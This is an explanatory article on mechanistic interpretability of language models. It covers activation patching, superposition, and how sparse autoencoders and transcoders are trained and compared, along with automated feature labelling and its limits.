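# Describing neural network computation in two steps: finding features, then tracing circuits

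## The two steps and the terms needed to follow them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers try to work out what the numbers do by studying the network, much as a programmer might work out what an undocumented program does from its machine code.

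One of the field's main methods has two steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, first identifies features, the interpretable building blocks that a model uses in its computations. It then describes the circuits through which those features interact to produce an output. Later, the paper divides the method into four parts: decomposing the network, describing the pieces, working out how the pieces interact, and validating the result. The first two parts make up step one, the third is step two, and validation checks both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme and adds a loop. When a description fails its test, the analyst has to go back and improve either the description or the decomposition underneath it. The loop is needed because the features and circuits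 are only hypotheses, which can be wrong even when the features have tidy labels and the circuits have plausible arrows.

### What happens inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. This vector, the token's embedding, is the starting value of its residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

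*x*_mid = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*_next = *x*_mid + MLP(*x*_mid)

Because each layer adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions from every part of the model, and an analyst can ask how large each contribution was. (The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector that analysts have to handle separately.)

Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains many parallel heads, and each head has two groups of weights. The query-key weights compare the current token's vector with the vectors of the tokens before it and turn the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The output-value weights determine what the head copies. They transform each source token's vector linearly, and the head adds the results to the current token's stream in proportion to the attention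 pattern. If the pattern is held fixed, the copying is linear.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which multiplies the incoming vector by its own input weights, sums the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A simple example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated variant in which two sets of input weights jointly determine each activation, but the output step is the same.

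After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Researchers usually use circuit analysis to explain one logit or the difference between two.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary toy circuit that combines these parts. The prompt is "Nobel Peace" and the correct next token is "Prize". At the token "Peace", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies the embedding of "Nobel" into the residual stream. A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize". No other part of the model matters for this prediction. Real circuits are much messier, but they are also subgraphs of interacting units that produce a behaviour.

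### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a unit matters, researchers change its activation and rerun the rest of the model. Seeing that the unit is active at the right moment isn't enough, because many units are active on any prompt, and a later layer may cancel what one of them adds.

The simplest change is ablation, in which the analyst sets the activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and checks what the model then gets wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either way, the damage alone doesn't show which information the unit contributes. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations on that prompt carry the information that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a unit will do damage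 if the unit matters for any of these.

Activation patching is more selective. The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, for example, one MLP layer. The analyst then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" means that this layer carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead show which components carry information about the language of the text. The analyst repeats the swap for every layer of interest, or for single heads, neurons or features.

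The result depends on which run the activations are pasted into. In the toy circuit, with random English words as the other prompt, pasting activations from the random run into the "Nobel Peace" run destroys the answer, whether at the embeddings, the head or the neuron, so all of them are necessary. Pasting from the "Nobel Peace" run into the random run restores the answer only at the neuron. Restoring the head's output isn't enough, because there is still a random word where "Peace" should be. An analyst who ran only this second experiment would wrongly conclude that the head had no part in the circuit.

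Redundancy can also make ablation understate a head's importance. Some models contain backup heads that take over a task when an experimenter ablates the head that normally performs it. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. The remaining 30 per cent is usually still visible, but the size of an ablation effect does not directly measure how much a unit normally contributes.

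### Which units to build circuits from

Ablation and patching work on units of any size, so an analyst still has to choose what the nodes of a circuit should be. The oldest choices are parts of the architecture, either whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) or individual neurons. An analyst can instead train a second model that re-expresses the network's activations in new units, and use those learned features as nodes.

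Components are few enough to test one by one, but they are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues object that a large component plays many unrelated roles across different texts, and Sharkey and colleagues note that even single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. An analyst learns little from finding that an MLP layer helps with a prompt when the same layer helps with thousands of other prompts for different reasons.

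Neurons are much finer, and they are the units in which the MLP layers compute. But many appear to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several things with no obvious connection.

Learned features are supposed to fix this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set, and a transcoder uses such features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues trained a set of 30 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which only on the order of a hundred are active at any one token. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, meaning something that the model represents and a person can name, such as Texas or a plural subject. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the concept and the learned unit, which makes it easy to assume that the two always match.

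*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables that the model uses. An analyst who works with heads or neurons knows that these units exist, but the resulting description may be too vague to be useful. A description based on learned features may be precise but concern something that the original model doesn't do. Ameisen and colleagues, who use learned features, point out that the rest of their procedure would also run on ordinary MLP neurons and still give useful insights.

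### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Circuit analysis began with neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on circuits in image-recognition networks, described many neurons that seemed to stand for recognisable visual concepts and to combine in understandable ways. Other neurons responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If such a neuron appears in a circuit, the analyst can't tell from its activation alone which of the four is involved.

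*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave the leading explanation. It hypothesizes that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks in which this happened. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through one arrangement from those networks that is small enough to check by hand.

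Take three concepts and only two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, one for each concept. To represent a set of active concepts, add up their arrows, each scaled by the strength of its concept. To read a concept back, take the dot product of the sum with that concept's arrow. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1 and with either of the others is −0.5, so every active concept leaks into the readings of the other two. With each active concept at strength 1, the readings are:

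| Active concepts | Readings for A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, all the leakage is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the recovery is perfect. When A and B are both active, each is recovered at only 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading could distinguish the result from the one produced when none is active.

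So the scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then two or more are active on only about one in a hundred of the inputs where any is active. The hypothesis seemed a natural fit for language models because most concepts are absent from most text. Few sentences, for example, concern both Texas and HTTP.

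Higher dimensions also reduce interference. Among *d* arrows of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with *d* larger than *m*, at least one pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of √((*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1))) or more. This limit is 0.5 for three arrows in a plane, as in the example, but only about 0.04 for 4,096 arrows in 512 dimensions. A trained network might not reach the limit, but a high-dimensional space can hold a great many directions that barely interfere.

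The same picture explains polysemantic neurons. Suppose the plane's two axes are two neurons, and arrow A points along the first axis. For simplicity, this ignores the fact that a ReLU neuron can't be negative. The first neuron then has the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, while the second has the value 0 for A, about 0.87 for B and about −0.87 for C. Each concept has its own direction in the plane, but neither neuron represents a single concept.

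Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts represented by perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions don't overlap, so nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues found another cause. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron, and the text contains four equally common concepts that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

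If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to look for the directions instead of the neuron axes. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues did this by training sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They learned sets of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one set of 4,096 in detail. Most of the features in that set were considerably easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters, and *Circuit Tracing* presented its circuits in 2025. The superposition account behind this work is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence from image models.

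## Step one: extracting features from a network

Researchers often call a set of learned features a dictionary, and they train every kind of dictionary in much the same way. They run the network over a large body of text and record its activations, choose how many features to allow, train the dictionary to reproduce the activations with few features active at a time, and check how much is lost. The kinds differ in which activations they read and which they reproduce, and this determines how easily the features can later serve as nodes of a circuit.

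### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE reproduces the same vector that it reads. If *x* is an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one layer for one token, the SAE computes

*a* = ReLU(*E x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *D a* + *c*

The matrix *E* is the encoder and has one row per feature. The feature's activation, one entry of *a*, measures how strongly *x* points along that row. The matrix *D* is the decoder and has one column per feature. The reconstruction *x̂* adds up the columns of the active features, each scaled by its activation. The vectors *b* and *c* are constant offsets. Training adjusts all four to reduce

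‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ (*a*_1 + *a*_2 + … + *a*_N)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature activations, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reproduce *x* perfectly through a dense mixture of individually meaningless features. The decoder columns also need a constant length. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every column, halving the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

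The order of the training data matters because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Ameisen and colleagues found that dictionaries were significantly worse when they didn't shuffle individual tokens. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to shuffle without storing all the activations first. They take 512 random tokens from each text, keep a pool of 163,840 tokens and draw each batch from it at random. They also rescale every layer's activations to the same average length and discard tokens whose vectors are more than 20 times as long as the average. Nearly all the discarded tokens are the first in a text.

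The analyst has to choose the number of features. More features usually lower the error, but the number isn't an estimate of how many concepts the network represents. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever active. The sparsity penalty can also distort which features appear. The penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so a feature for the word "lion" may replace a more general feature for words that start with L, which then doesn't activate on "lion". This is called absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce it by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, this lowered a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

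Two numbers describe the result. One is the average number of active features per token, which papers write as L0. The other is the normalised error:

(average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x̄* is the average activation vector. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average. Allowing more active features lowers the error, so the two numbers need to be read together.

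A dictionary can have a low reconstruction error without capturing what the network uses. Squared error favours directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to the region around one such direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations devoted two. Changing the activations along that direction, except at the first token, barely affected the output. Analysts therefore also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises.

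### Why the choice of dictionary matters for circuits

An SAE describes the network's state at one point, but step two requires knowing how one state leads to the next, and an MLP layer of nonlinear neurons may lie between them. Suppose an SAE feature before the MLP adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If everything else in the stream adds 1, the neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3. If everything else adds −5, the activation stays at zero and the feature has no effect. An SAE feature after the MLP typically combines many neurons, so the earlier feature's influence on the later one changes from prompt to prompt.

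Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use surnames to illustrate the difficulty in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP. It wouldn't show whether English surnames would also activate that later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but doesn't show how much the connection matters on any particular prompt.

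A transcoder replaces the MLP layer instead of describing its output. It reads the layer's input *x* and predicts the layer's output *y*:

*a* = ReLU(*E x* + *b*)

*ŷ* = *D a* + *c*

Training minimises ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² plus the same L1 penalty. The equations are almost the same as the SAE's, but the rows of *E* now describe what the layer reads, and the columns of *D* describe what it writes. The transcoder is itself an MLP, but it is much wider than the original and has few neurons active at once.

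Once transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, each feature writes to the residual stream and later features read from it. The stream only adds. So, leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of feature *i* to the input of a later feature *j* on the same token is

*a*_i × (*d*_i · *e*_j)

where *d*_i is the decoder column of the earlier feature and *e*_j the encoder row of the later one. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every prompt. Only the activation *a*_i changes. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 to the later feature's input, whatever else the text contains. The analyst can compute the dot product for the Polish and English surname features without running a single prompt. Contributions through an attention head need an extra factor for the attention pattern and the head's linear map, but they stay just as simple if the pattern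 is held fixed.

Shi and colleagues point out that the dot product is a property of the transcoder, so it describes the original model only as well as the transcoder approximates the MLP. A positive contribution also doesn't guarantee that the later feature fires, since that feature's total input may still be below the threshold.

### Transcoders compared with SAEs

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE, which receives as input the vector it has to reproduce. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoders' simpler circuits come with worse features. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, they replaced an MLP layer's output with either a transcoder's prediction or an SAE's reconstruction. With the same number of active features, the transcoders raised the model's loss as much as the SAEs or less. Their advantage seemed to grow in the larger models. However, the researchers had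 tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

They also compared the interpretability of 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M, viewing them in shuffled order without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. Of the features with a clear pattern, 16 SAE features but only 6 transcoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

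Another of their tests used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should continue with a later year. They kept only a few transcoder features of one important MLP layer in GPT-2 small and set the rest to zero, then did the same with the layer's neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. This advantage disappeared when they added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original layer, so the features described what the layer does compactly but incompletely.

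*Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reported the opposite ranking. On Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs did. It lists possible explanations, including Gemma's gated MLPs and training improvements that help SAEs more than transcoders.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a similar problem and a remedy. Their skip transcoder adds a linear map *S* from input to output:

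*ŷ* = *D* TopK(*E x* + *b*) + *S x* + *c*

TopK keeps only the largest activations. *S* handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features don't have to approximate it. The table shows the percentage increase in the model's loss when each dictionary's output replaces that of an MLP layer.

| Model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
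| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | not tested | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | not tested | 0.53 |

The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE on loss, and oddly it did worse still with more active features. But its features were easier to interpret. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, a language model given only a description of a feature could tell which texts activate it 79 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for SAE features. Skip transcoders did best on both loss and interpretability in every model. Their drawback is the map *S*, which is dense and which Paulo and colleagues did not interpret. Because *S* is linear, it shouldn't interfere with tracing contributions from feature to feature. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs in an image generator, where transcoders without a skip connection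 matched SAEs or did slightly better.

These comparisons can't show whether the features are correct, because nobody knows the correct features for GPT-2 or Gemma. To get around this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active pass on their output. The layer's output is therefore an exact sum of 8 known vectors, and most of the neurons are easy to interpret. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, so either could in principle have found this exact decomposition.

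The transcoder reached a normalised error of 0.01 and the SAE 0.038. Korznikov and colleagues then found the learned feature closest in direction to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. So the SAE reconstructed over 96 per cent of the variance even though its features mostly didn't align with the neurons' output vectors. This is strong evidence against judging a dictionary by its reconstruction error alone.

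This result is weaker evidence that transcoders find the right features in ordinary models. The layer under test has almost exactly the form of a transcoder, which gives the transcoder an advantage. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by changing the transcoder's sparsity rule so that it no longer matched the layer. The transcoder still led, with 0.661 against 0.378 when only four features could be active. But the transcoder and the layer were both still wide with few active units, while ordinary MLPs have many neurons active at once. Transcoders and ordinary MLPs may still be more alike than the superposition account suggests, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as neurons in disguise.

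On this evidence, transcoders, preferably with a skip connection, are better than SAEs for circuits that pass through MLP layers. SAEs are still useful because they work on any activation vector, including the residual stream, while a transcoder is trained to approximate a particular part of the network.

### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often turns up again and again. If ten successive MLP layers all strengthen the representation of Copenhagen, the analyst may get ten Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder can use one. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, as before, but each of them can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a model with *L* layers, Ameisen and colleagues define it by

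*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

*ŷ*_ℓ = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*_1 + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*_2 + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*_ℓ

Here *x*_ℓ is the residual stream input to the features at layer ℓ, *ŷ*_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, and *D*(*k*→ℓ) is the decoder matrix from the features of layer *k* to the output of layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds that feature's own learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so weak and probably accidental matches don't count as activations.

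The loss again has two terms, each summed over all layers:

reconstruction: Σ ‖*y*_ℓ − *ŷ*_ℓ‖²

sparsity: λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*_i‖ · *a*_i)

The second sum runs over every feature *i*. The vector *d*_i joins all the decoder columns of that feature. The penalty multiplies by the length of this vector, so shrinking activations and lengthening decoders to compensate does not lower it. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, and the constant *c* sets how soon it levels off. Once a feature is clearly active, making it more active barely increases the penalty, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

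CLTs are large because their features write to many layers. For a 36-layer model, separate transcoders have 36 decoder matrices in total, while a CLT has 36 + 35 + … + 1 = 666. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they reach a given quality with far fewer features.

They trained their largest dictionaries on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku:

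| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

These active features are spread over all the layers, so the 18-layer model averages about five per layer. Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features and more than twice as many active ones, yet its error is almost twice as high. Within each model, larger dictionaries gave lower errors.

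A stricter measure is how often the next token matches. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with CLT features at once, producing what they call a replacement model, and compared its most likely next token with the original's. This test is stricter because every layer after the first receives input that already contains the errors of earlier layers. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched on about 50 per cent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easy tokens that make up much of ordinary text. Even allowing for this, the replacement model is too inaccurate to study in place of the original, so circuit analysis on a single prompt needs corrections for the errors.

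CLTs also produce shorter and more complete circuit graphs than per-layer transcoders, but they can skip steps that the original model takes because their features can write to much later layers. Per-layer transcoders remain a reasonable alternative. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to find circuits in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 features in each transcoder.

### Controlling how many features are active

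The L1 penalty makes the activations of active features too small. Suppose a single feature, whose decoder column has length 1, should have the activation *m*. Training minimises (*m* − *a*)² + λ*a*, where *a* is the activation the feature gets, and the minimum is at *a* = *m* − λ/2. Every active feature is therefore too weak by λ/2, and any feature that should be weaker than that gets an activation of zero. A higher penalty leaves fewer features active but distorts the reconstruction more.

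TopK removes the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst chooses the number of active features directly. Features that never reach the top *k* receive no training signal and can stay dead permanently. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which up to 90 per cent of features in very wide SAEs were dead. A better initialisation and an extra loss term, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed, reduced this to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million features.

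Giving every layer of a CLT the same number of active features wastes some of them, because some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With 10 active features in every layer, the normalised error was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 per cent in the last. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores on each token. A feature's score is its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder columns, which measures the total size of the output the feature would contribute.

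The comparison covered four rules, each with 32,768 features per layer. BatchTopK shares one budget across all layers and tokens in a training batch.

| Rule | Active features per token | Normalised error | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | not reported |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

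Cross-Layer TopK gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 active features and the last layer fewer than one on average. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the final nine. Overall, the method improved on ordinary TopK by only half a percentage point. BatchTopK did slightly better during training, at 27.0 per cent. In use, however, there is no batch to share a budget across, so fixed thresholds replace the shared budget. These thresholds were too high, especially for rare features.

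JumpReLU's poor result should be interpreted with caution. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features, but their penalty weakened as the number approached the target, so the number stalled at 452. JumpReLU might not have done as badly with the older tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues, which the experiment didn't test. Still, the experiment shows how much tuning JumpReLU can require, since each attempt to reach a chosen sparsity means retraining the dictionary.

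Zhuo and colleagues also compared circuits by building attribution graphs for 100 prompts and measuring how much of the influence from prompt to output passed only through features. Cross-Layer TopK came first with 61.7 per cent. Despite its high error, JumpReLU came second with 58.9 per cent, ahead of ordinary TopK with 57.7 per cent, probably because it had more active features to carry the influence.

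Better sparsity rules won't eliminate the errors soon. In the same experiments, doubling the number of features lowered the error by about 11 per cent of its value, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9 per cent. If the first trend continued far beyond the range tested, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features.

### Software for training CLTs

The main practical obstacle to using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is their size. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs, describing their features automatically and producing attribution graphs. Its example is a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the CLT's encoders and decoders have about 20 billion parameters in total, some twenty times as many as the model itself.

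CLT-Forge splits the features among several GPUs, each of which computes its own features' contribution to every reconstruction. Once few enough features are active, it also reduces computation in the decoder by looking up only their columns instead of multiplying by the whole matrix. With JumpReLU the number of active features varies, so the library has to monitor it to determine when to switch to the lookup. Cross-Layer TopK fixes the number in advance, which makes this simpler, and Zhuo and colleagues report that training steps were 2.9 times faster than with their conventional setup.

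Activations also take up a lot of storage. The Llama run used 300 million tokens, and their activations at every layer would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes, but the lower numerical precision introduced a 12.5 per cent error into the stored values. Training took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, a normalised error of 20 to 30 per cent.

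The research group EleutherAI maintains another open library, for TopK CLTs, that computes activations during training instead of storing them. Several smaller projects handle models the size of GPT-2. Many analysts can avoid training by using published dictionaries. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released dictionaries for its whole Gemma 3 family. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the release also contains CLTs. Zhuo and colleagues have published the weights of their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base.

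## Working out what a feature means

Training a dictionary produces features identified only by number. To label one, an analyst looks at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, and a labeling error carries over into the explanation of every circuit that includes the feature.

### Reading a feature's inputs and outputs

Ameisen and colleagues run the model on public text datasets and collect the snippets that activate each feature most strongly, marking the activation strength at every token. They also collect snippets with weaker activations, down to near zero, because a feature that responds strongly to one thing may respond weakly to others.

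A list next to the snippets shows which tokens the feature directly promotes or suppresses. A feature writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the analyst can compute these effects by taking the dot product of that vector with the weights that produce each token's logit. The list is usually more informative for features in late layers, because early features affect the output mainly through the layers that follow.

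Features near the model's input or output are the easiest to label. Input features, common in early layers, activate on a particular token or a few closely related ones. Output features, common in late layers, promote particular next tokens, and analysts give them labels of the form "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label one, Ameisen and colleagues often also had to look at which other features it connects to.

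An output feature can look like an input feature. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature of Gemma 2 2B that activates on "is" at the end of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". From this prompt alone, it seems to detect that word. On related prompts it also activates on "as" and "the", and most strongly by far on a "the" directly before "capital". They labelled it "say capital".

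Such mistakes are hard to catch, because analysts rarely know every input on which a feature activates. For two-digit addition, however, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They found that they had made many mistakes when working from text examples alone. Because of what came next in the texts, they had labeled one feature "sum ends in 5", but it activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Testing the feature on a sum such as 7 + 8 would have exposed the error, because a real "sum ends in 5" feature should activate there too. Checking the list of promoted tokens wouldn't have helped, since the feature does promote answers ending in 5. The wrong label would also have hidden a step of the circuit, in which "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features both feed into features for the final digit.

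### Automated labels and their scores

No team can read examples for millions of features, so researchers have language models write the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations of SAE features over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. This costs about $200 per million features.

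The choice of passages affects the label. Labels based on only the strongest examples were concise and specific but often didn't fit weaker activations. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths fit more of the activations, though some were too broad to be informative.

To score a label, a second language model uses it to predict where the feature activates. The table lists three ways of doing this, the cost of each with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, and the correlation between each method's scores and human ratings of 81 labels.

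| Score | The scoring model's task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the passages in which the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. Suppose a feature activates on "the", but only in legal texts, and its label is just "the word 'the'". The label will do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but badly on detection because nearly every passage contains "the".

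A good score can overstate how useful a label is. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but a typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. A label that correctly sorts about 90 per cent of each kind would probably pick out the one active passage among 10,000 ordinary ones, along with about 1,000 inactive passages.

Labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as good as a human's by these scores. But Ameisen and colleagues found human labels generally more reliable, and used automated ones only occasionally, as a starting point. Both findings can hold because a label can predict where a feature activates without identifying its role in a circuit.

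Labels based on activating texts work especially badly for some output features. One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues strengthen the feature while the model is writing and measure how much easier it becomes to guess the label from the output. Features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining descriptions of inputs and outputs worked best. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent to propose, test and revise labels.

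### Similar scores from untrained networks

Even a label that perfectly predicts a feature's activations doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a further control, they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE.

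In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks' features had fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained networks' features. The noise control scored near chance. The random networks' features probably scored above the control because a random network still gives a word the same embedding each time it appears, so an SAE can find easily labeled features that activate on a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks".

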